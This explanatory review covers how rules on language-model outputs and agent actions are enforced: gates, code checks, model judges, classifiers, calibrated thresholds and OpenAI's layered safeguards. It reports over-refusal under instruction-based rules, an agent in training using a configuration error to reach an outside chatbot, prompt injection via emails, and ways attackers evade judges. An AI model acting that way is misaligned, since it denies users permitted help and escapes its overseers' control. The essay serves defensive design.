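Cruz's controller estimates the risk of a format error at each step and intervenes more strongly as the risk rises, for example by lowering the temperature or going back a few tokens. It doesn't apply a strict mask throughout, because Cruz found that doing so damaged free text inside the fields. Nearly a quarter of the JSON outputs were therefore still invalid, whereas a strict mask throughout would have made every finished output valid. The controller also did worse on formats with multi-line text, and it added delay without any benefit when the model already got the format right.

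If a program can calculate the right refund, the model doesn't need to supply the amount. It can name the order and the returned item, and the program can look up the price. This removes arithmetic errors, but the model may still pick the wrong item.

### Approval gates

An approval gate checks each tool call the model proposes before the tool runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces a gate called ContrAgent that enforces rules about both the content and order of an agent's actions.

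In one of their examples, an agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and only up to 42 dollars. The gate keeps a record of the conversation's events. Suppose the record shows an approval and the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The order of events is right but the amount is too high, so the gate blocks the call before any money moves. The agent then receives a message that names the rule and, where possible, the step it should take instead. The gate also deletes the rejected call from its record so that later checks don't count it as a refund.

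Blocking an agent's calls can't make it take a required step, such as sending a confirmation after every refund. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent about unfinished steps at the end of the conversation and records a violation if they remain undone.

The approval may come from a person. The gate then guarantees that someone approved the refund but not that they read the request carefully. A refund of 90 to a customer who is owed 40 can get through most of these checks:

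| Method | What it guarantees | When a refund of 90 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Every finished output is an integer from 0 to 100 | Always |
| Check against the order | No refund exceeds the recorded payment | If the customer paid at least 90 |
| Approval gate | No refund happens without an approval or above the limit | If someone approved it and the limit is at least 90 |
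| Calculation by the program | Every refund equals the recorded price of the item the model named | If the model named the wrong items or the price is wrong |

### Enforced rules compared with instructions

A vendor could instead write the rules into the model's instructions, which is easier than programming a gate. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and hotels. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. They ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per area and three trials of each condition.

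| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None (1.96 s in total) |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Instructions blocked most forbidden tasks, but they also made the agent refuse many permitted ones. This problem grew with the number of rules, and the agent with instructions succeeded on only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more rules. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructions blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while the gate still blocked 98%.

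These conditions favour the gate because SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured rules, which Xiao and colleagues translated into code. A company whose refund policy is a page of ordinary prose would first have to decide what each sentence means. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, ran a similar comparison on an assistant that answers questions about 25 listed Korean companies. The assistant must not reveal internal record numbers or recommend buying or selling shares. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, received these rules in its instructions in all three conditions. Each condition covered 40 questions asked three times, and ten of the questions tried to make the assistant break a rule.

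| Condition | Answers that broke a rule | Ordinary questions refused | Rule-breaking requests blocked | Answers counted as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30 of 120 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Code check with a prepared replacement | 0 of 120 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter without a replacement | 0 of 120 | 4 of 90 | 28 of 30 | 88 of 120 |

With instructions only, the model broke a rule in all 30 runs designed to provoke a violation and in none of the 90 ordinary runs. The failure was therefore not a rare result of random sampling, and a tester would have found it by asking any of the ten provoking questions once. The experiment showed no difference between code and instructions on ordinary questions, although 90 runs without a violation can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

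The filter and the code check both stopped every violation, but they differed mainly in how they handled a failed answer. When an answer failed the code check, a program wrote a replacement from a template and verified facts, whereas the filter could only edit the answer or refuse. Ahn and Kim count a refusal as a lost answer even when the user asked for a forbidden share tip. On ordinary questions alone, the filter let 86 of 90 answers through.

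The zeros also depend on how the program detects violations. It searches for phrases that recommend buying or selling, so it could miss an answer that steers an investor towards a share without using any of them.

In another experiment, Ahn and Kim ran the same code with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90 times each. The checks on forbidden phrases, internal records and source links passed in all 270 runs. But 72 of the final answers failed at least one other check, for example because they left out a required source reference or section. The system recorded these failures but didn't correct them all, so a failed check in the log doesn't mean the software withheld the output.

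### A valid decision and a misleading reply

A gate on tools also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which attackers hid instructions in emails and other text that the agents read. Across 22 models, rules written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that got past the gate, the agent made no harmful tool call, and some of these attacks affected only its written reply.

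If the refund program approves `{"refund": 40}` and the model then writes, "We have refunded your order in full," the customer is misinformed even though the decision is valid. Tang and colleagues' system for personalised advice has the same gap. It turns the user's confirmed constraints into rules, selects relevant evidence, and has a model propose a structured decision. A program checks the decision against the rules before the model writes the reply. The guarantee covers the decision, but Tang and colleagues state that the reply can still be ambiguous or imply something the decision doesn't support.

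In tests on 360 invented cases with each of three models, the system made no decision that broke a rule the program checked, but it reached a decision in only 49% to 60% of runs. With one of the models, MiniMax-M2.7, it decided half of the cases and otherwise asked a question, declined, or asked the user to change a constraint. It was probably right not to decide many of the others, because a reference version given the correct evidence decided only 61% of the cases.

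The same check also prevented violations when the model received the user's whole history, but only 0.3% to 9.2% of those runs produced a decision. A strict check can therefore make a system safe but almost useless if the model rarely gets what it needs to pass.

The checks didn't improve the wording of the replies. Two other models graded replies in 90 cases and rated the wording slightly more coherent with ordinary prompting and no checks.

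A shop can prevent some misstatements about refunds by having a program insert the approved amount into a sentence that staff have written. If the model has to write the reply, code can compare every amount in it with the decision. This check would catch a wrong amount, as in "we have refunded 90 dollars", but would miss a false claim that the shop refunded the customer "in full", because that phrase contains no number.

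### How well real agents check their model calls

The controlled tests use rules that researchers chose and programmed carefully. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers do in practice, analysing 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a language model and acts on the output. The agents include coding tools, research assistants and personal assistants, and total 13.4 million lines of code. Of the separate outputs these calls produce, 48% either determine what the program does next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, only the program or another model uses the output.

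To find missing checks, the researchers needed a list of what each call should check, and they used language models for much of this work. One agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol described each call's purpose without mentioning how the code worked. A second agent, which never saw the code, used the description to list the necessary constraints, such as "the chosen tool must be one of those on offer". A third listed the constraints already in the program, and a fourth compared the two lists. Weng and colleagues kept the agents separate because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever the code omits.

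Three of the authors reviewed this work and made 17,428 judgements. They checked every item in most steps and a sample of items in the two largest. Two reviewers labelled each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. One chance-corrected measure of agreement ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Cohen's kappa was lower for some steps, such as the lists of necessary constraints (0.60), but kappa can be low when nearly all the labels are the same.

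The results look much better when one counts checks than when one examines what they cover. Of the 496 calls, 82% have code checks both before and after the call, but the programs fail to meet 63% of the 2,699 constraints that the calls need. For 39% of the constraints, the program checks only some values, conditions or routes. Another 15% have no check, 5% conflict with what the program does, and 4% have a check that comes too late or is too weak.

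Of 492 calls, 26 (5.3%) meet every constraint on their list, while the typical call meets a third of its constraints. The 5.3% is low partly because a call must meet every constraint to count. If a call has four constraints and an independent 37% chance of meeting each, it has about a 2% chance of meeting all four.

Programs often check the form of an output but not its meaning. One program uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a negative answer that starts any other way counts as approval. In 146 cases, a program handles an invalid output or a failed check by continuing with a default, which breaks the condition that a failing output must not be passed on.

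Developers also rely on the model for decisions that code could make. The study found 268 format rules, such as limits on the length of a list, that appear only in the model's instructions. Calls that control the program's actions are only slightly better protected than others, with 61% of their constraints unmet compared with 66% for other calls.

The strongest protection is to withhold the ability to break a rule, for example by never giving the model access to a tool it doesn't need. This protection was missing at PocketOS, where a token let the agent delete a database. Only a quarter of the constraints that Weng and colleagues judged to need this level of protection have it.

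The researchers examined all 1,697 gaps by hand and excluded 83% as unable to cause serious harm, for example because another check catches the bad value or the program never uses it. For 114 gaps, adding the missing check would block or narrow a route to a harmful result. These 114 gaps come from 60 underlying faults, of which 38 require an attacker, five can come only from a model's own mistake, and 17 can be triggered by either.

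The researchers triggered 38 of the 60 faults. For each one, they wrote the smallest code change that enforced the missing constraint, which took between 1 and 366 lines. The changes stopped the original fault in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35, and they completely closed 23 of the faults. Most of the other 15 need a judgement about meaning, stronger isolation between programs, or infrastructure that a small change can't add.

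In 15 of the 22 cases without a failure, the fault didn't trigger because the model or the service hosting it didn't produce the bad value. The program itself had no defence, so switching to another model could trigger the fault even if the program's code stayed the same.

The tests used up to ten phrasings per fault and one substitute model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so they don't show how often these faults occur in normal use. Commercial products with private code may also have better checks. The 63% figure depends on which constraints were listed as necessary, and other analysts might have chosen others. But the successful fixes don't depend on the length of the lists, and they are good evidence that developers are leaving out checks that work.

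### Requirements nobody wrote down

A program can pass every check and still fail in a way that none of them covers. The refund rule in Xiao and colleagues' example requires an approval and limits the amount, but it doesn't require the money to go to the right account, so an approved refund of 40 dollars to a stranger passes. Their system can check the account too, if someone adds that condition.

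Huang states this limit in the study of 456 recorded runs of a phone company's agent. Each check tests a condition that someone has written as a formula, so the checks miss any failure that no formula describes. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer still had data left and said so. It then sold the customer extra data, although the only reason for the sale was that the data had supposedly run out.

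A rule about the order of actions wouldn't catch this sale. Huang also proposes requiring every action to rest on reasons that still hold according to the agent's own records. A program can check this if another component correctly extracts the reasons from the conversation, which takes judgement. Even then, Huang's method doesn't detect when someone misleads the agent with a selection of true facts.

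Adding different kinds of checks left fewer runs unflagged. The benchmark's own scoring flagged 231 of the 456 runs. A rule checker raised the total to 391, an approximate check of the agent's reasons raised it to 401, and a monitor that predicts failure from the early part of a run raised it to 407. Some of the flags may be false alarms, particularly those from the monitor. Huang warns that the absence of a flag on the other 49 runs is not evidence of compliance.

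To find unwritten requirements, a vendor can have people read a random sample of live conversations that passed every check. Each new problem they find can become another rule. If they read 300 conversations and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share with a problem, but only for problems the readers would recognise.

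## Enforcing requirements with classifiers and model judges

Whether a reply contains medical dosing advice depends on its meaning, which no short program can reliably determine. A vendor can instead have a second model check each output and block those that seem to break the rule. This model may be a classifier, which developers train on labelled examples of one fixed policy, or a judge, which is a language model that receives the rule along with the output. Developers can change a judge's rule by editing its text, without the retraining that a classifier would need.

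### From a rule to a decision

The vendor first turns the rule into a question, such as "Does the reply tell the user how much of a medicine to take?" The judge reads the conversation, the reply and the question, and scores every possible next token, as any language model does. The software needs only the scores for "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

The software blocks the reply if s reaches a threshold that the vendor sets. The score s lies between 0 and 1 but isn't necessarily an accurate probability. For example, perhaps only 70% of the replies that a judge scores at 0.95 really break the rule.

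Suppose people have graded 100 replies that break the rule and 1,000 that don't, and the judge's scores for them give these results:

| Threshold | Failing replies blocked | Acceptable replies blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 2 of 1,000 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 95 of 100 | 120 of 1,000 | 5% | 12% |
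| 0.1 | 99 of 100 | 400 of 1,000 | 1% | 40% |

Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once. That takes a better judge or a better question.

As the threshold falls, each additional failure stopped also means blocking more acceptable replies. If one live reply in 1,000 breaks the rule, a million replies contain 1,000 failures. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 200 more of them and blocks about 8,000 more acceptable replies, or 40 for each failure stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 50 more and blocks about 80,000 more acceptable replies, or 1,600 for each. The vendor therefore needs an estimate of the live failure rate to choose a threshold. The graded sample can't provide one, because the vendor decided how many failures to include.

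### Checking a thousand rules at once

A deployed assistant may have to follow hundreds of written rules, and a judge that checks them one at a time has to process the same conversation hundreds of times. Pitis and colleagues built a verifier that processes the conversation once for all the rules. For each rule, it returns the probabilities that the reply satisfies the rule, that the reply breaks it, and that the rule doesn't apply.

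The verifier relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The input contains the conversation, then the reply, then all the questions. A mask lets each question draw on the conversation, the reply and its own words, but not on the other questions. The software also numbers each question's tokens as if they came directly after the reply. A verdict therefore stays the same when the vendor adds, removes or reorders other rules. A small final layer turns the last token of each question into the three probabilities.

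Answering 1,000 questions of 32 tokens each about a 4,000-token conversation requires processing about four million tokens if a model rereads the conversation for each question, but 36,000 if it reads the conversation once for all of them. The larger, four-billion-parameter version of the verifier finished this job in 1.81 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor, and 100 questions took 0.28 seconds. An ordinary judge of the same size would have needed an estimated 6.8 seconds, even with the conversation stored for reuse.

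Much of this advantage depends on the surrounding software. When Pitis and colleagues ran the models on vLLM, which also reuses stored text, an ordinary judge that answered in one token and the verifier's underlying model both took about 8.1 seconds for 1,000 questions. A judge that wrote out its reasoning took 14 seconds.

The next table compares the verifier's accuracy with that of three larger judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-Next-80B. F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct, and macro F1 averages F1 over the possible verdicts. Balanced accuracy gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

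| Task | Measure | Toronto verifier | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations under three regulations | Accuracy | 88.8% | GPT-5.4, 83.9% |
| Invented conversations in health care and card payments, absent from training | Accuracy | 77.7% | GPT-5.4, 75.5% |
| Real calls about insurance benefits | Accuracy | 86.5% | GPT-5.4, 83.9% |
| Conversations with about 14 rules each (DynaBench) | F1 | 88.5% | Gemma, 92.2% |
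| Harmful replies (BeaverTails) | F1 | 82.6% | Qwen, 80.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Balanced accuracy | 95.1% | Qwen, 70.1% |
| Steps in mathematical solutions (PRM800K) | Balanced accuracy | 82.1% | Qwen, 84.5% |
| Claims supported by a document (LLM-AggreFact) | Balanced accuracy | 76.3% | Qwen, 81.7% |
| Terms of contracts (ContractNLI) | Macro F1 | 84.2% | Qwen, 71.2% |

The verifier beat the larger judge on six of the nine tasks, but only the verifier had extra training for each kind of task. Before that training, one version of it scored 68.3% on the three regulations, well below GPT-5.4, and 45.6% on the insurance calls, slightly worse than answering "satisfied" every time. A vendor that wants similar results therefore needs labelled examples from its own product.

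The instruction-following result is also a reason to use code to check requirements that code can decide. The verifier got about one in twenty cases wrong, even though the rules in that test include a minimum of 100 words and the researchers had used a program to produce the correct answers.

Systems with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error. On the insurance calls, GPT-5.4 found 86.1% of the violations, but only 60.2% of its alarms were correct. The verifier found 75.1%, and 82.4% of its alarms were correct. It marked 19.4% of the violations as satisfied and the others it missed as inapplicable. The verifier gave most of the violations it wrongly approved a confidence of at least 0.9, so sending uncertain cases to a person would not have helped much. Reviewing the least certain 30% of calls would have raised the share of violating calls with at least one violation flagged from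 84.7% to only 87.4%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common violations are. About half of the 543 DynaBench conversations break a rule. The published figures imply that the verifier missed 5% of those and raised false alarms on about 19% of the acceptable conversations, while Gemma missed 11% and raised false alarms on 4%. If one in 1,000 live conversations broke a rule, then in a million conversations the verifier would block about 950 that broke a rule and about 187,000 that didn't.

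False alarms also accumulate as the vendor adds rules. If each of 1,000 rules has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of acceptable replies will trigger at least one. Keeping the overall false-block rate at 1% would require each rule to raise a false alarm on only about one acceptable reply in 100,000. Checking 1,000 rules in under two seconds is therefore useful for blocking only if each verdict is extremely accurate. Pitis and colleagues recommend the verifier for monitoring and for deciding what to escalate, but say it isn't reliable enough to enforce rules alone. They haven't tested it against agents trained to get past it.

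### Where the verifier's training labels came from

The verifier was trained on 393,531 examples, all labelled by models. One model proposed a label, then two judges from different model families labelled the example independently. If they disagreed, a third judge labelled it too.

Three of the paper's authors checked 75 examples without seeing the models' labels. They reached a majority verdict and could find the final label for 69 of these. The final label matched the majority in 61 cases, or 88.4%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 94% because the sample is small. When all three people agreed, the label matched their verdict 95.8% of the time, so some of the mismatches are probably cases that people also find unclear. The sample contained no examples from the safety part of the training data.

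The verifier reproduces errors in its training labels. The audit confirmed nine mistakes by the model that had proposed the original labels, and a verifier trained on those labels repeated all nine. The judges corrected eight of the nine labels, and a version trained on the corrected labels agreed with the human majority on seven of the nine.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

A judge answers only the question it is given, which may be narrower than the rule. Pitis and colleagues limit their questions to those an informed auditor could answer from the conversation alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" qualifies, while a question about compliance with all relevant securities regulations doesn't. They exclude questions that depend on outside knowledge, purely subjective judgement or outcomes that appear only after a long time. But whether a financial adviser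 has met the duty to act in a client's best interest may depend on fees and alternatives that the conversation never mentions.

Translating an instruction into a question can also lose part of what it requires. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 tell the model to use accurate medical information where relevant. The paper translates this into the question of whether the medical information in the reply, if there is any, is accurate. A reply that leaves out an important warning would pass that check, although it arguably breaks the original instruction.

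Many rules apply only under certain conditions. A chatbot may have to disclose that it is an AI when it talks to a consumer, but not when it returns data to another program. If a log doesn't show whether the user is a person, nobody can tell whether the rule applies. The verifier returns "not applicable" both in this case and when the rule clearly doesn't apply. A vendor can ignore the clear cases but should have someone look into the unclear ones.

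People have the same difficulty when a question omits the conditions. The authors labelled 75 items from the test on regulations and disagreed with the benchmark's label on 18. In 12 of those, they thought the rule didn't apply, while the benchmark counted it as broken. Once they saw the conditions that trigger each rule, nine disagreements remained, five of them unanimous. GPT-5.4 never received these conditions, whereas the verifier could learn them from its training examples. This may explain part of the verifier's lead on that test.

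Wording affects models too. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 split the DynaBench rules into an average of 1.5 questions each. When they gave an earlier version of the verifier only one question per rule, its F1 fell from 85.0% to 72.7%. Gemma did better with the original rules, scoring 92.2% with them and 80.7% with the questions, because the questions made it less likely to report violations. A vendor therefore has to test the translation of rules into questions together with the judge.

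Some rules are never turned into questions. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses wrong legal advice on topics such as tips and evictions. To estimate how many rules such a chatbot must respect, the researchers had a model list the relevant laws. One pass listed 21 legal frameworks but missed five areas where journalists had documented wrong advice. Repeated passes listed 141 frameworks and covered all the documented areas. Extrapolating from a sample of 30, the researchers estimated that there were about 2,100 separate provisions. No lawyer appears to have checked the list, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

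### Classifiers on production traffic

Anthropic uses "constitutional classifiers" to screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes. Models generate training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed, and the classifiers learn to tell the two kinds apart. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, collects Anthropic's published figures.

In Anthropic's 2025 evaluation, the classifiers raised the refusal rate on live Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7%. The 2026 figures are much lower. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates the added compute at about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two refusal figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the extra refusals in 2025 may have been correct. At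 a rate of 0.05%, a service receiving ten million harmless queries a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

The compute figures are also estimates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from live traffic and calculated how many tokens each classifier would process. For simplicity, Anthropic assumed that a classifier reads the finished reply instead of checking the text as it appears.

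Anthropic used 10,000 synthetic attacks to measure how many attacks classifiers miss. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A sample of this size makes the 4.4% figure precise to within about 0.4 percentage points, but only for attacks like those in the test. Determined users have got past filters of this kind.

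None of these figures is a miss rate for live traffic. To measure one, Anthropic would need a sample of harmful live replies found without the classifiers, and finding rare failures requires grading many replies.

The figures also cover only the subjects in the constitution, so a low refusal rate for questions about dangerous weapons provides no evidence about false refund promises or sycophancy. Pitis and colleagues point out that each set of classifiers enforces one fixed constitution, so a new kind of rule requires new training data.

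A cascade can reduce the compute needed for checking. A small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. If the small classifier uses 0.5% of the model's compute and flags 5% of traffic, and the stronger one uses 10% for each request it checks, the total is about 1%. A cascade also reduces false blocks, because the software blocks only what both classifiers flag. But a failure that the small classifier misses never reaches the stronger one. If the first misses 2% of failures and the second misses 3% of those it receives, the cascade misses 4.9%.

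OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner assesses. *Exstill* reports that the Safety Reasoner sometimes runs asynchronously, meaning that the product doesn't wait for its result. This avoids delays, but a failing reply may reach the user before the result arrives, in which case the check serves only as monitoring.

### Whether the model and its judge make the same mistakes

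The relevant miss rate is the share of failures by the model being checked that the judge does not detect. It can be much higher than the judge's miss rate on other models' failures if the judge and the model it checks have learned the same falsehoods.

Suppose a medical assistant produces 100 failing replies. In 80 of them it made a random slip, and in the other 20 it relied on an outdated dose limit that the judge also uses. If the judge misses 5% of the slips and 90% of the outdated doses, it misses 22 of the 100. A test on failures written by people who don't rely on the outdated limit might show a miss rate of only 5%.

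The amount of overlap also depends on what the judge has to decide. Deciding whether a dose is safe requires the same medical knowledge as writing the reply, but detecting whether the reply mentions a dose requires only understanding the text. A rule against all dosing advice is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against wrong dosing advice, although it also blocks correct advice.

The Toronto experiments show how strongly the errors of similar models can overlap. Pitis and colleagues trained three copies of their verifier that differed only in random seed, and ran them on 37 insurance calls that contained violations. On average, each copy failed to flag any violation in 15.3% of the calls. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same call about 0.4% of the time. They all missed the same four calls (10.8%), about 30 times the rate expected from independent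 errors. Those four calls account for 12 of the three copies' 17 misses, and they would still get through if all three copies were run and any call flagged by at least one was blocked.

Models from different families probably share fewer errors than copies of one model do. In the label audit, the panel of judges corrected eight of the first model's nine confirmed errors. This is limited evidence about different families, since the first model and one of the two main judges were both Qwen models, and the nine cases were selected because the first model got them wrong. Across the whole audit, the final labels still disagreed with the human majority in 8 of 69 cases.

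Combining the Toronto verifier with Gemma also helped on DynaBench. The verifier picked the three rules a conversation was most likely to have broken, and Gemma made the decision. The combination's F1 was 94.6%, compared with 88.5% for the verifier alone and 92.2% for Gemma alone. Part of the gain came from giving Gemma a shorter list of rules, so it doesn't show that the two models' errors are independent. The combination did slightly worse than Gemma alone on conversations with ten or fewer questions.

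A vendor can measure how often judges miss the same failures by having people grade a random sample of live replies, then running several judges on the replies that people marked as failures. People may miss some of the same failures as the models, particularly on technical subjects, but expert graders or reference documents can reduce that problem.

### A threshold with a statistical promise

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that limits the miss rate without assuming that the judge's scores are accurate probabilities. The vendor collects n failing outputs, has the judge score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of future failures, the vendor calculates

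k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. With 299 failures and an α of 1%, k is 3, so the software blocks everything that scores at least as high as the third-lowest known failure.

The proof assumes that the next failing output comes from the same source as the 299 and that no two scores are equal. That output is then equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. It escapes only if it takes one of the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/300, or 1%. With fewer than 99 known failures, k would be zero, and no threshold based on their scores could support a 1% guarantee.

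The 1% miss rate is an average over all the samples of failures that the vendor might have collected, so the rate for a particular sample may be higher. With 299 failures, there is about a 6% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%, and with 999 failures that chance falls to about 0.5%. The method also doesn't limit false blocks. If the judge can barely tell failing replies from acceptable ones, the threshold will be so low that the software blocks nearly everything.

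The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the next failure could equally well have been one of those in the sample. Changes in traffic can break this assumption. Suppose the vendor calibrates the judge on failures in English, and later a tenth of the failures are in Portuguese, where the judge misses half. The miss rate rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. The original calculation can't detect the increase because it doesn't use the new scores. Retraining the main model can also break the assumption, even if users behave as before, because the new model may fail in different ways. Attackers break it deliberately by searching for failing outputs that score low.

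The Toronto verifier's results give some idea of how much a miss rate can change. The verifier found 87.4% of violations in conversations from the areas its training covered, but 73.0% in health care and card payments. The share of violations where it marked the requirement as satisfied rose from 5.6% to 11.1%.

If a vendor knows how much more common each kind of failure has become, it can give those failures more weight and recalculate the threshold. A new kind of failure has no old examples to reweight, so the vendor has to collect some. Recalibrating every month keeps the sample recent but still leaves the vendor exposed to changes within the month.

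### Layers of protection at OpenAI

Any one classifier can miss failures, so a company can combine it with other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it from other systems (sandboxing), blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. This is the company's own account of its safeguards.

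The balance between the layers changes as a model moves towards release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
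| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without internet access. Isolation matters less after release because a public model has to communicate with users and often with their software. A safety review of the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage.

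Monitoring can limit harm without preventing the first bad action. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

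OpenAI says it monitors most internal and external uses of its most capable models, including every internal use that involves tools. According to *Exstill*, the company also monitors all tool use by Astra customers for signs of misalignment and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users who seem to be misusing a model, for example to prepare cyberattacks. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier that sees one exchange at a time can't do. Requests that each look harmless may reveal a plan when read together. OpenAI can then act against the accounts, but by then the users already have the model's replies.

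The same unusual request may cause the model to fail and also get past the classifier and the monitor. To estimate how much risk remains after all the layers, an outsider would therefore need to know how often each layer misses failures that got past the others.
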